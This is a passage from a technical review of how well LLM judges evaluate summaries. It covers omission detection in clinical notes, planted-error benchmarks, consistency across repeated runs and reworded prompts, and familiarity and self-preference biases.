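As on REALSumm, the judges did better at ranking systems. When gpt-4-0314 compared summaries in pairs, its ranking of the five systems for missing information matched the human ranking exactly. The newer gpt-4-1106-preview had a correlation of 0.400 on the same task. Five systems form only ten pairs, and the newer model reversed three of them, so the gap is weak evidence that the older model was better.

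GPT-4 favored longer summaries more than people did. The team measured how often each agreed with a simple rule that always prefers the longer summary. For overall quality, agreement with the rule was 0.30 for gpt-4-0314 and 0.11 for people. When judging irrelevant information, people tended to prefer the shorter summary (−0.27), while gpt-4-0314 slightly preferred the longer one (0.10). This reading assumes that two column headings in the paper's table are swapped, because the table as printed would mean that people thought longer summaries left more out.

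### Who should write the key facts

Key-fact scoring leaves the hardest decision, which facts matter, to whoever writes the list instead of the judge, and researchers have not settled who should write it. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to identify a definitive set of facts that a text should include. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* likewise acknowledges that importance can be subjective and that a dataset's reference summary may not be the best guide to it. It defends fixed lists on the grounds that every summary is scored against the same one, so comparisons between summaries should still be fair. That argument does not help a developer who wants to know whether one summary has left out anything important.

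The size of the facts also affects the scores, because a statement split into more facts counts more in an unweighted list. In the football example, four of the seven facts that BART's summary covered came from a single sentence of the reference. Counting that sentence as one fact would have lowered the score from 7/13 (54%) to 4/10 (40%) with no change to the summary. *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that the definition of an atomic unit is still ambiguous, and proposes replacing these units with questions and answers about who did what in each sentence.

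Writing units by hand is expensive and takes expertise, so several teams have tried to automate it. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes one such system, Lite³Pyramid, which replaces hand-written units with short three-part statements. A program extracts these by identifying who did what in each sentence. As with FineSurE's machine-written facts, a person has already selected the content.

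Another method skips the list and asks the judge directly what is missing. Dejl and colleagues compared this with two more elaborate methods, one that extracts statements and checks which ones follow from others, and one that generates questions and compares the answers. They tested all three on answers to questions with background texts, not on summaries, and used open-weight judges instead of GPT-4. In a manual check of 50 cases, the direct method's output was entirely correct in 88%, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for the statement method, but its output is less detailed, which leaves fewer opportunities for a mistake. Its results also varied more from one judge model to another, and with long texts it sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words.

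These methods all need a standard of relevance, which the direct method takes from the user's question. A general summary has no question to answer, so the standard has to come from what its readers need. For this reason, Song and colleagues believe people are best suited to write key facts. For example, a summary of a medical consultation should include every symptom and the recommended treatment, while a summary of a sales call should include the customer's problem and what will happen next.

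An organisation that knows what it needs can set one standard for all its summaries. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o judge (snapshot not named) answered three yes/no questions about each of 522 customer-support cases: whether the summary covered the customer's issue, whether it included what the agent had promised, and whether it was true to the conversation. An expert auditor supplied the correct answers. GPT-4o matched the auditor better than the ordinary human annotators did on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster.

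## Experiments that plant additions and omissions

People who label the errors in model-written summaries can overlook some and disagree about others. Experimenters can avoid this by planting an error in a sound summary. They then know exactly what is wrong and can use the original to test whether the judge reacts to that one change. They can also produce errors that are hard to collect in other ways, such as the omission of one particular fact.

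Planted errors may be unlike the errors that summarisers make. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, first tested checkers on 150 examples, most of them with a crude error such as a swapped date or pronoun. SummaC, a small specialised checker, had a balanced accuracy of 96.8%, and the original GPT-4 had 91.3% with simple prompts. The ranking reversed on SummEdits, the team's own benchmark of subtler edits, where GPT-4 fell to 82.4% and SummaC to 58.8%.

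Judges detect planted additions and alterations far better than planted omissions. Changing how the judge is asked about omissions has helped little, while giving it a list of facts to check has helped more.

### Small edits to faithful summaries

Laban and colleagues built SummEdits from ten kinds of text, including news, US bills, sales calls and scenes from Shakespeare, in three steps:

1. An annotator checks a summary against its source and discards it if it is unfaithful or badly written.
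2. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes many slightly edited versions of each remaining summary.
3. The same annotator labels each version as faithful, unfaithful or borderline, and the team drops the borderline ones.

One summary reported that European Commission staff were "forced" to delete TikTok from their work devices. Changing "forced" to "instructed" kept the summary faithful, but changing it to "not required" made the summary unfaithful. The annotator already knows the source and assesses only a small change, so the labels are cheap and consistent. Excluding borderline cases, Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.92. The benchmark has 6,348 summaries, of which 37% are faithful.

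GPT-4 scored 82.4%, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people, who had seen the unedited summary. When the team showed GPT-4 that summary too, it scored 88.9%, so most of the gap came from the annotators' extra information rather than better reasoning. In ordinary use a judge has no unedited version to compare, so 82.4% is the better guide to GPT-4's performance in practice.

GPT-4 did best on inserted negations (92.7%) and inserted facts (87.0%). It did worse when an edit changed a name or phrase (82.2%) or replaced a word with its opposite (81.3%). Its score rose from 81.0% on unfaithful summaries with one type of edit to 94.3% on those with all four, since it needs to detect only one error to give the right verdict. Among the types of text, it scored lowest on bills (71.1%).

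A judge may reach the correct verdict without finding the error. The researchers knew what was wrong in the 150 crude examples, so annotators could check the models' explanations. Of 16 language models, only GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Bard explained the error correctly more than half the time. *SummExecEdit* (2024), a later benchmark that also uses edits by language models, scores both detection and explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected errors most accurately, at 73%, but the highest combined score was 0.49, by Claude 3 Opus.

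All four types of unfaithful edit in SummEdits add or change words rather than omit facts, which is common in research with planted errors. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) reduced more than 35 error types from earlier work to eight, none of which is an omission. The study traced how small open-weight judges react to particular changed words, and an omission leaves no such words to trace.

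### Five hundred pairs of clinical notes

AI scribes draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested whether a judge that reads both the transcript and the note can detect information missing from the note. The study comes from Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and one of the judges tested is Composo's own. The team used GPT-5.4 as the main judge model and repeated some tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test GPT-4, so the results concern its successors and competitors.

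Language models audited 98 clinician-written notes from public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note, so the team could not use the notes unchanged as the correct answers. Claude Opus 5 listed the facts in each transcript without seeing a note, and other model calls checked the list. Models then produced the clean versions by correcting the notes to match the lists.

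Each of the 500 pairs consists of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The copy lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered one in 202. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed the checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The main analysis uses 112 clean notes and 495 pairs, 293 of which have omissions.

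In the paired test, the judge scores the two notes in each pair separately. It earns one point if it scores the flawed note lower and half a point for a tie. Its result is its average over all pairs, so random guessing would average 0.5. One judge scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave equal scores in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or 0.585.

Fox and colleagues compared eight designs, varying whether the judge checks faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether it answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or eight times. GPT-5.4 had no reasoning budget, so it could not work through the problem before answering. The table shows four of the designs. Its last two columns come from a different test, in which the judge sees one note and decides whether to flag it.

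| What GPT-5.4 checks and how it answers | Paired test, added or altered content | Paired test, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

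Across all eight designs, the paired result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. In four of the designs, the judge was told to check only faithfulness, which is an unfair test of omissions because a note that leaves out a fact can still be faithful. But the omission results were little better in the other four, where the judge was also asked about completeness, at 0.54 to 0.63.

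The single-note results matter more in practice because a real note has no clean version to compare it with. No design flagged notes with omissions much more often than clean ones while keeping false alarms at 10% or less, the rate the team considered tolerable. Changing the threshold did not help. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flawed note gets a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one, was between 0.50 and 0.58 for every design.

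Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored higher on added or altered content (0.951 and 0.961) than on omissions (0.551 and 0.683) in the two designs that the team repeated with it. With the better design, it flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of clean notes, so not every model performs near chance on single notes. Gemini's minimum setting includes some reasoning, which may explain part of its lead.

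Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or wrong statements. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

### Why "is anything missing?" is a hard question

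When a summary omits something, the judge has no claim to check against the source. To decide whether anything is missing, the judge has to recall everything important in the source, search the summary for each item and notice when one isn't there. The question "is anything missing?" doesn't list those items, and a judge that replies with a single score may never go through them.

Language models also struggle to notice omissions outside summarisation. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A short program could do this perfectly, but GPT-4o had an average F1 of 42.0% and GPT-4.1 had 49.3%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, reached 71.2%.

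The same team also inserted foreign lines into the poems. Three models found nearly all the insertions, with F1 scores of about 99.5%. Their F1 scores on deletions from poems were 73.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 32.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and 30.2% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. A deleted line has no position in the copy for attention to act on. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, and GPT-4.1 mini's average F1 rose from 35.5% to 52.1%. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the marker also shows where each deletion is. Such markers cannot be used when judging summaries, since nobody knows in advance where the gaps are.

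The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would struggle to spot one important gap in an otherwise good summary. Summaries should also be harder to check than these documents because they reword the source. But all 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show how well current models do.

### Asking differently

Fox and colleagues tried five ways to improve GPT-5.4's detection of omissions without changing the basic task. The first three were the choices in the eight designs, and each raised the paired result slightly:

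- Asking about completeness as well as faithfulness added 0.04 to 0.08.
- Asking for a score instead of a yes/no answer added 0.04 to 0.07.
- Combining eight answers instead of using one added 0.01 to 0.05.

None of this produced a usable detector for single notes. For example, when the team asked the judge about completeness, it flagged more notes with omissions but also more clean ones.

The fourth remedy was rewording the judge's instructions. With an instruction that omissions are not errors, Composo's own judge scored 0.518 on the paired test. Deleting the instruction lowered the score to 0.505. Telling the judge to report clinically important omissions raised the score to 0.556 and increased the share of flawed notes flagged from 16.4% to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. The new wording therefore helped a little, but the judge was still close to chance on the paired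 test.

Finally, the team used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a language model read descriptions of the mistakes made with it, and rewrites the prompt. In the main experiment, GEPA kept or rejected new prompts based on their results on 20 consultations. The best new prompt for checking individual facts scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on those consultations but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. The best new prompt for judging whole notes gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, far less than the normal variation between runs.

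GPT-5.4 had no reasoning budget in any of these tests, and it may do better with one. Giving the plain completeness prompt a large budget raised its paired result from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of 151 pairs. Reasoning also improved the scores on added and altered content, so it did not close the gap between these errors and omissions.

### Listing the facts first

The approach that worked better was to replace the open question with many specific ones, much as FineSurE does when it matches key facts to a summary. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline with four stages:

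1. Claude Opus 5 reads only the transcript and lists its clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. GPT-5.5 removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. GPT-5.5 takes a second look at the facts marked absent and can restore one only by quoting the words in the note that express it.

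The program flags a note if any fact graded critical is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions (72 of 293) and falsely flagged 2.7% of the clean ones (3 of 112). It caught 39.7% of the notes whose missing fact was critical.

The list of facts accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. On the 151-pair subset, GPT-5.4 scored 0.570 on omissions with the plain completeness prompt and 0.634 when the prompt also contained the list. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.786.

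Detection also depends on how the program combines the verdicts. The average share of facts captured was 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, because one missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes an average. On the same subset, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% at the same rate. A developer who reports only a coverage percentage may therefore hide the most useful part of the result, which is whether a critical fact is missing.

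The second method uses a single long prompt that GEPA generated in an earlier experiment. It instructs GPT-5.4 to make a mental inventory of the important facts, check the note for each one, then check the note's claims against the transcript. Without a reasoning budget, the method flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of clean notes, so it barely distinguished the two. With a large budget, and counting a note as flagged if it scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs, it flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of clean notes.

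| | Pipeline | Single long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired test, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |

The difference in cost is smaller than it looks, because the single prompt needs three runs to reach its detection figure. The pipeline also identifies the missing fact, whereas the single prompt gives only a low score. But the pipeline is poor at detecting added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't remove any listed fact from the summary. A developer would therefore need a separate faithfulness judge as well.

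There is stronger evidence that listing facts helps in the pipeline than in the single prompt. With the same reasoning budget, the plain completeness prompt did as well as the long one on the paired test for omissions (0.670 versus 0.669). The team did not test whether the plain prompt could also produce a usable flag.

The pipeline has its own advantage because it resembles the procedure that created the test, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the fact lists for both. Fox and colleagues respond that another fact-listing method, which used different prompts and had GPT-5.4 extract the facts, scored 0.801 on omissions in the same subset. A physician who did not know which judge had produced which verdict also reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and the best ordinary judge, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. However, that physician co-wrote the study, and no outside clinician has checked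 the omission labels.

### Facts that survive elsewhere

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its main place in the note but appears elsewhere. In one case, the examination section no longer recorded an important finding, but the clinician's assessment still referred to it. A check for whether the note contains the finding will correctly pass. Of the 57 notes that fully restated the missing fact elsewhere, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

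Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the text. Of the 61 surviving restatements in the whole collection, 55 were under a different heading from the deleted statement, and a clinician who reads only the examination section would miss the finding. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. In a short news summary, one clear mention is enough, so nothing has been omitted by the usual definition of coverage. Without these 57 notes, the pipeline's detection rate would be 30.5% and the single prompt's 44.1%.

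### Notes from real scribes

The team also ran three judges on 261 notes written by commercial scribes. A panel of language models had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no error in the other 174. At its original threshold, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the notes without errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out many things, so thresholds that the team had set on unusually complete notes produced far more flags. Some of the apparent false alarms among the 174 notes may be real omissions that the panel missed.

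After the team chose a stricter threshold for the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight ordinary designs, with no adjustment, caught 29.9% at 9.8%, which is clearly better than chance and much better than its result on the planted omissions. This may be because several gaps are easier to notice than one, or because some of the 87 notes also contained false statements and the judge reacted to those instead. The near-chance results therefore apply to a single gap in an otherwise complete note, and a judge may do better on notes with many faults.

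### Supporting and conflicting studies

Fox and colleagues describe several other 2026 studies relevant to the asymmetry between additions and omissions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues tested judges on the completeness of medical chatbot answers and found AUCs at or slightly above chance. Better instructions changed how many answers the judges flagged but not how well they separated complete answers from incomplete ones. This supports the result for omissions on a different task, but the study included no added errors, so it does not test the asymmetry.

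Two other studies compare the two kinds of error. Chen and colleagues asked models to review answer keys with planted defects, and the models caught inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Dahlberg and colleagues found that a judge of clinical notes reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications.

Hussain and colleagues found the opposite in mental-health chatbot responses, where F1 was higher for omissions than for additions. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the different task and to the measure, since F1 depends on how common an error is. A judge that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 if half the texts contain the error, but only 0.18 if a tenth of them do. Omissions may therefore have had a higher F1 only because they were more common, or the asymmetry may be weaker for short chatbot replies. Comparing the two error types at equal false-alarm rates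 would help to decide between these explanations.

### Changing the source instead of questioning the judge

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) change one fact in the source and measure, without asking a judge, whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. Suppose someone changes "eight months" to "three months" in the Tarnley Bridge item. The model should then assign a much lower probability to the summary sentence "Repairs will take eight months". The probability of a summary that does not mention the duration should stay about the same.

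The calculation uses the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of a fixed summary *S*. If ℓ(*S* | *X*) is that average with the original source *X*, and *X*′ is the changed source, then the effect of the change is

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

Suppose the average is −1.50 with the original source. If it falls to −1.62 after the change, Δ is 0.12, which suggests that the summary contains the fact. If it falls only to −1.51, Δ is 0.01, which suggests that the summary omits it. The full method averages Δ over up to three replacements for the same fact.

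The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries from QMSum, with the target fact in only one summary of each pair. For four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.713 and 0.779 with one replacement and between 0.764 and 0.825 with several. The best other method they tried, a small model that checks whether the summary implies the fact, reached 0.640. With replacements from other examples, the AUC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the method responds to the chosen fact.

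Paraphrasing the source sentence can also make the summary less likely, because the summary no longer repeats the same words. Karkehabadi and colleagues measured this effect and subtracted it. On the 76 pairs for which they had a usable paraphrase, the AUC with one replacement fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the original signal therefore came from shared wording, which is a serious weakness for abstractive summaries.

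The benchmark partly measures loss of precision, because the "omitted" version in the published examples often replaces an exact detail with a vaguer one, such as "nearly three quarters" with "a large share". Twelve pairs had construction defects, although removing them barely changed the results. The method also requires someone to choose the fact and a model that reports the probability of a given text. It could serve as a second check on a known list of facts, but it can't be used to find what a summary should have included.

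### From clinical notes to other summaries

Models probably also struggle with open questions about omissions outside clinical notes. In one of the comparison methods in the *COVERAGE-TRACE* experiment, Qwen2.5-14B read the meeting transcript and the summary and judged eight times whether the summary omitted something. The method's AUC was 0.552, within the range that GPT-5.4 achieved on the clinical notes. This is modest support because Qwen2.5-14B is a much weaker model, but the result fits the pattern in *AbsenceBench*.

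The success of fact lists is harder to transfer to ordinary summaries. A clinical note should record nearly everything of medical importance, so a missing critical fact is usually a fault. An ordinary summary should leave out most of its source, so nearly every fact in a long list would be missing from it. Fox and colleagues saw this problem even with clinical notes. The alternative fact-listing method used about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not cover them all, so it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. When the team's own pipeline counted facts graded "supporting" as well as "critical", it flagged 35.7% of the clean notes.

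Judging coverage therefore depends on deciding which facts are essential, and medicine has clearer standards for this than most subjects. Even so, two language models that graded the importance of the same medical details without guidance agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric that defined each grade by its consequences for the patient, a pair of models reached 0.66. A company could write a similar rubric for its own summaries, but general news summaries have no such standard, so the detection rates from the clinical notes are probably too optimistic for them.

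## Repeated runs, reworded prompts and preference for a model's own writing

A judge's verdict should depend only on the source and the summary. It should stay the same if a developer reruns the prompt, fixes a typo in it or replaces one model's summary with an equally good one from another. The effects of rerunning or rewording the prompt are easy to test because nobody needs to know the right verdict. A model's preference for its own summaries is harder to test because those summaries may really be better.

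Open-weight judges give conflicting judgments on identical runs, although the most consistent one tested did so on at most about a tenth of summaries. GPT-4o's ratings of faithfulness and relevance were stable when researchers added typos and synonyms to the prompt. Five judges from 2026 each rated their own summaries higher than the other judges did, most of all on faithfulness, but human-written summaries were still rated best overall.

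### Identical runs

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each judge's three sets of answers, as if three annotators had produced them.

The first test used the SummaC benchmark, which combines 5,212 test summaries from six older datasets, including SummEval and FRANK. The judge labeled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source.

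| Judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Most that two runs could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 34% of summaries |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 11% |

The last column follows from the definition of alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two labels, chance disagreement is at most 50%, so an alpha of 0.79 means that two runs differ on at most about 11% of summaries. The true figure is lower if the judge uses one label much more often than the other.

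The prompt may have caused some of the contradictions. It lists missing key points as one kind of factual inconsistency, which mixes coverage into a test of faithfulness. Nearly every summary leaves something out, so the judge has to decide each time whether an omission is serious enough to count.

On SummEval's scale of 1 to 5, repeated ratings from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3-32B agreed well for coherence and consistency but poorly for fluency. All three judges were less stable when choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, with alphas from 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen3-32B made the same choice in all three runs for only 61.3% of those pairs. Adding worked examples to the SummaC prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed how stable any judge's answers were across runs.

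The best evidence on how consistently GPT-4 models score summaries across repeated runs comes from the FineSurE experiments, where GPT-4 Turbo's three runs agreed closely. Each score in those experiments combined several small judgments. Haldar and Hockenmaier did not rerun any GPT-4 model.

Inconsistency also limits how strongly a judge's scores can correlate with human ratings. The random part of a score is unrelated to the human rating, so the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two runs. If two runs correlate at 0.64, a single run cannot correlate with human ratings at more than 0.80.

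Taking the majority verdict of several runs removes some of the randomness. The table shows balanced accuracy on SummaC.

| Judge | Single run, average | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting across repeated runs made every judge more accurate, but only by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. If each of Qwen3-32B's verdicts had an independent 79.4% chance of being right, a majority of three would be right about 89% of the time. The majority was actually right 80.6% of the time, so most of the model's mistakes must recur from run to run, and more votes would not correct them.

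With sampling turned off, the judge always gives its most probable answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this lowers accuracy, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the normal variation between single runs. The main drawback is that taking a vote over repeated runs can no longer improve accuracy, because every run gives the same answer.

### Temperature 0

Developers who want repeatable verdicts usually set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to 0. The model should then always choose the most probable next token. Its replies may still vary on a commercial service, because the probabilities may not be exactly the same on every run.

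One reason repeated runs can differ is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real models use more digits but perform billions of such additions, in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing at the time.

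Rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two possible answers are almost tied. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.4501 to a score of 4 and 0.4499 to a score of 5, a rounding difference can reverse the choice. A judge that writes out its reasoning first has many more chances to diverge, because one different word early on can lead to a different argument and verdict. The provider may also update the software that runs the model, which could change the results.

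A judge that passes every summary is perfectly repeatable, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Temperature 0 can also hide close cases from the developer. If a model gives "unfaithful" a probability of 0.55 and "faithful" 0.45, it will answer "unfaithful" nearly every time at temperature 0, while twenty replies sampled at temperature 1 would split roughly 11 to 9.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

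Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured how much trivial edits to a prompt affect a judge. Seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (snapshots not named), scored SummEval summaries at temperature 0 using an original prompt and three edited versions:

- The typo version has misspellings in five words that a language model had paid particular attention to.
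- The newline version has three extra line breaks between sentences.
- The paraphrase version replaces five verbs or adjectives with synonyms.

Item response theory is the family of methods that includes the Rasch model from the earlier study of SummEval. Here each summary takes the place of a student and each version of the prompt takes the place of an exam question. The model assumes that the probability of summary *j* scoring at least *k* with prompt *p* is

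P(*Y* ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the quality of summary *j*, α is how sharply prompt *p* separates good summaries from bad ones, and β is the quality at which a summary has an even chance of scoring *k* or more with that prompt. All four prompts share the same θ for a given summary, so the model attributes any differences between their scores to α and β.

To measure consistency, Choi and colleagues grouped the summaries by the score they received and calculated the variance in estimated quality within each group. They combined these variances into one number for each of the four prompts. Their measure, C<sub>V</sub>, is the standard deviation of those four numbers divided by their average. They treat values up to 0.10 as acceptable.

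| SummEval dimension | C<sub>V</sub>, GPT-4o | C<sub>V</sub>, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (faithfulness) | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Relevance | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Fluency | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.06 |

GPT-4o was stable on the two dimensions closest to faithfulness and coverage. GPT-4o-mini was equally stable on relevance but very unstable on faithfulness, so developers who switch to it to save money cannot assume it will be as stable as GPT-4o.

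C<sub>V</sub> does not detect a uniform shift in scores, however. If a typo made GPT-4o raise every score by one point, the same summaries would still be grouped together and C<sub>V</sub> would be 0, but a developer who accepts only summaries that score 4 or more would now accept those that had scored 3. The team also treated replies at temperature 0 as deterministic, so some of the measured sensitivity may be ordinary variation between runs.

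A second measure, marginal reliability, estimates how much of the variation in θ reflects differences between summaries rather than uncertainty in the estimates. Both OpenAI models scored at least 0.88 on all four dimensions, above the usual minimum of 0.7. But "quality" here means whatever the judge's scores have in common, so a judge that consistently rewarded long summaries could also get a high value.

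GPT-4o's scores can be stable without agreeing with human ratings. Choi and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of θ estimated from GPT-4o's scores and from human scores. The distance was largest for consistency (0.55), where GPT-4o was very stable, and smallest for coherence (0.27), where it was least stable. The distance for consistency is probably large partly because nearly all the human consistency scores are at the top of the scale.

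### Larger changes in wording

Two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies six ways judge prompts vary, including the role they assign ("You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge") and the grammar of the instruction ("Compare" or "Your task is to compare").

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of responses to ten questions, using two prompts with the same meaning. One began "You are an impartial judge", while the other asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Each model judged each question 20 times with each prompt. The majority choice differed between the prompts on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Taking the majority of 20 answers removes much of the randomness, so the wording probably caused some of these differences,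 but ten questions are too few to estimate how often it does.

Rewording had a larger effect in a different task, judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 judge prompts and found that rewording alone, with the prompt's structure unchanged, moved the share of replies judged harmful by up to 20.1 percentage points. Summary judges may not be equally sensitive, but the result shows that a stable ranking is not enough when a developer reports a rate, such as the percentage of unfaithful summaries.

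Results on summaries also depend on which model is the judge. Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, tested Google's Gemini 1 on SummEval and concluded that it was not robust to altered inputs. GPT-4o's stability under small edits may therefore not extend to other models or larger changes. Choi and colleagues regard a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

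An experiment should repeat the original prompt to separate the effect of wording from chance. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) does this on SummEval by having the judge score the summaries twice with an identical prompt and once with the 1-to-5 scale reversed. The difference between the two identical runs shows how much scores can be expected to vary when nothing changes.

Researchers can also reword the summary instead of the prompt. *SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of computer incident logs, used Claude Opus 4.6 to rephrase 90 reference summaries. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the rephrased versions nearly full marks and gave much lower scores to versions that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. This is encouraging, but the judges could compare each version with the original reference, which is easier than judging a summary from the source alone.

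### Favoured scores and familiar text

LLM judges give some scores more often than others, whatever the summary. This is one of the problems that G-Eval's probability weighting addresses. Stureborg and colleagues also found skewed ratings in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024). A judge that favours one score looks consistent because it keeps repeating that score.

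Stureborg and colleagues also report an anchoring effect: when a judge rates several qualities in a single reply, each rating pulls the next towards it. If GPT-4 has just given a clumsy summary 2 for fluency, it may give it a lower score for faithfulness even if every claim is correct. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) also concludes that earlier scores make later ones less independent. A simple precaution is to ask about each quality in a separate request, as Haldar and Hockenmaier did on SummEval. This uses more tokens because each request has to include the source.

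GPT-4 also has a bias towards predictable text, which Stureborg and colleagues call familiarity bias. They used GPT-3 to calculate the perplexity of SummEval summaries and compared it with the ratings. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more strongly than the human experts did.

Predictable summaries may be better written, which would justify some of the preference. But the judges' ratings also fell as the perplexity of the source article rose, while the experts' ratings showed no such relation. There seems to be no good reason to give a summary a lower score because its source is written unusually.

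Familiarity bias could make a judge model favour its own summaries even if it cannot identify who wrote them. A model tends to generate text to which it assigns high probability, so its own output will usually be familiar to it.

### When a higher score is a bias

A test for self-preference needs a measure of quality other than GPT-4's scores, since GPT-4 may rate its own summaries higher because they are better. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average of 4.4 and another model's summaries 4.0, the gap reflects a real difference in quality if careful readers also prefer GPT-4's summaries by 0.4 points, but self-preference if they find the two sets equally good.

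Liu, Iter and colleagues used human preferences to test whether G-Eval with GPT-4 favours summaries written by a GPT model. They took summaries by freelance writers and by text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, from the news study by Zhang and colleagues, where annotators had already compared them in pairs. They grouped the pairs by whether the annotators preferred the human summary, preferred the GPT-3.5 summary or found them equally good. G-Eval gave the GPT-3.5 summaries a higher average score in all three groups, even where annotators had preferred the human ones.

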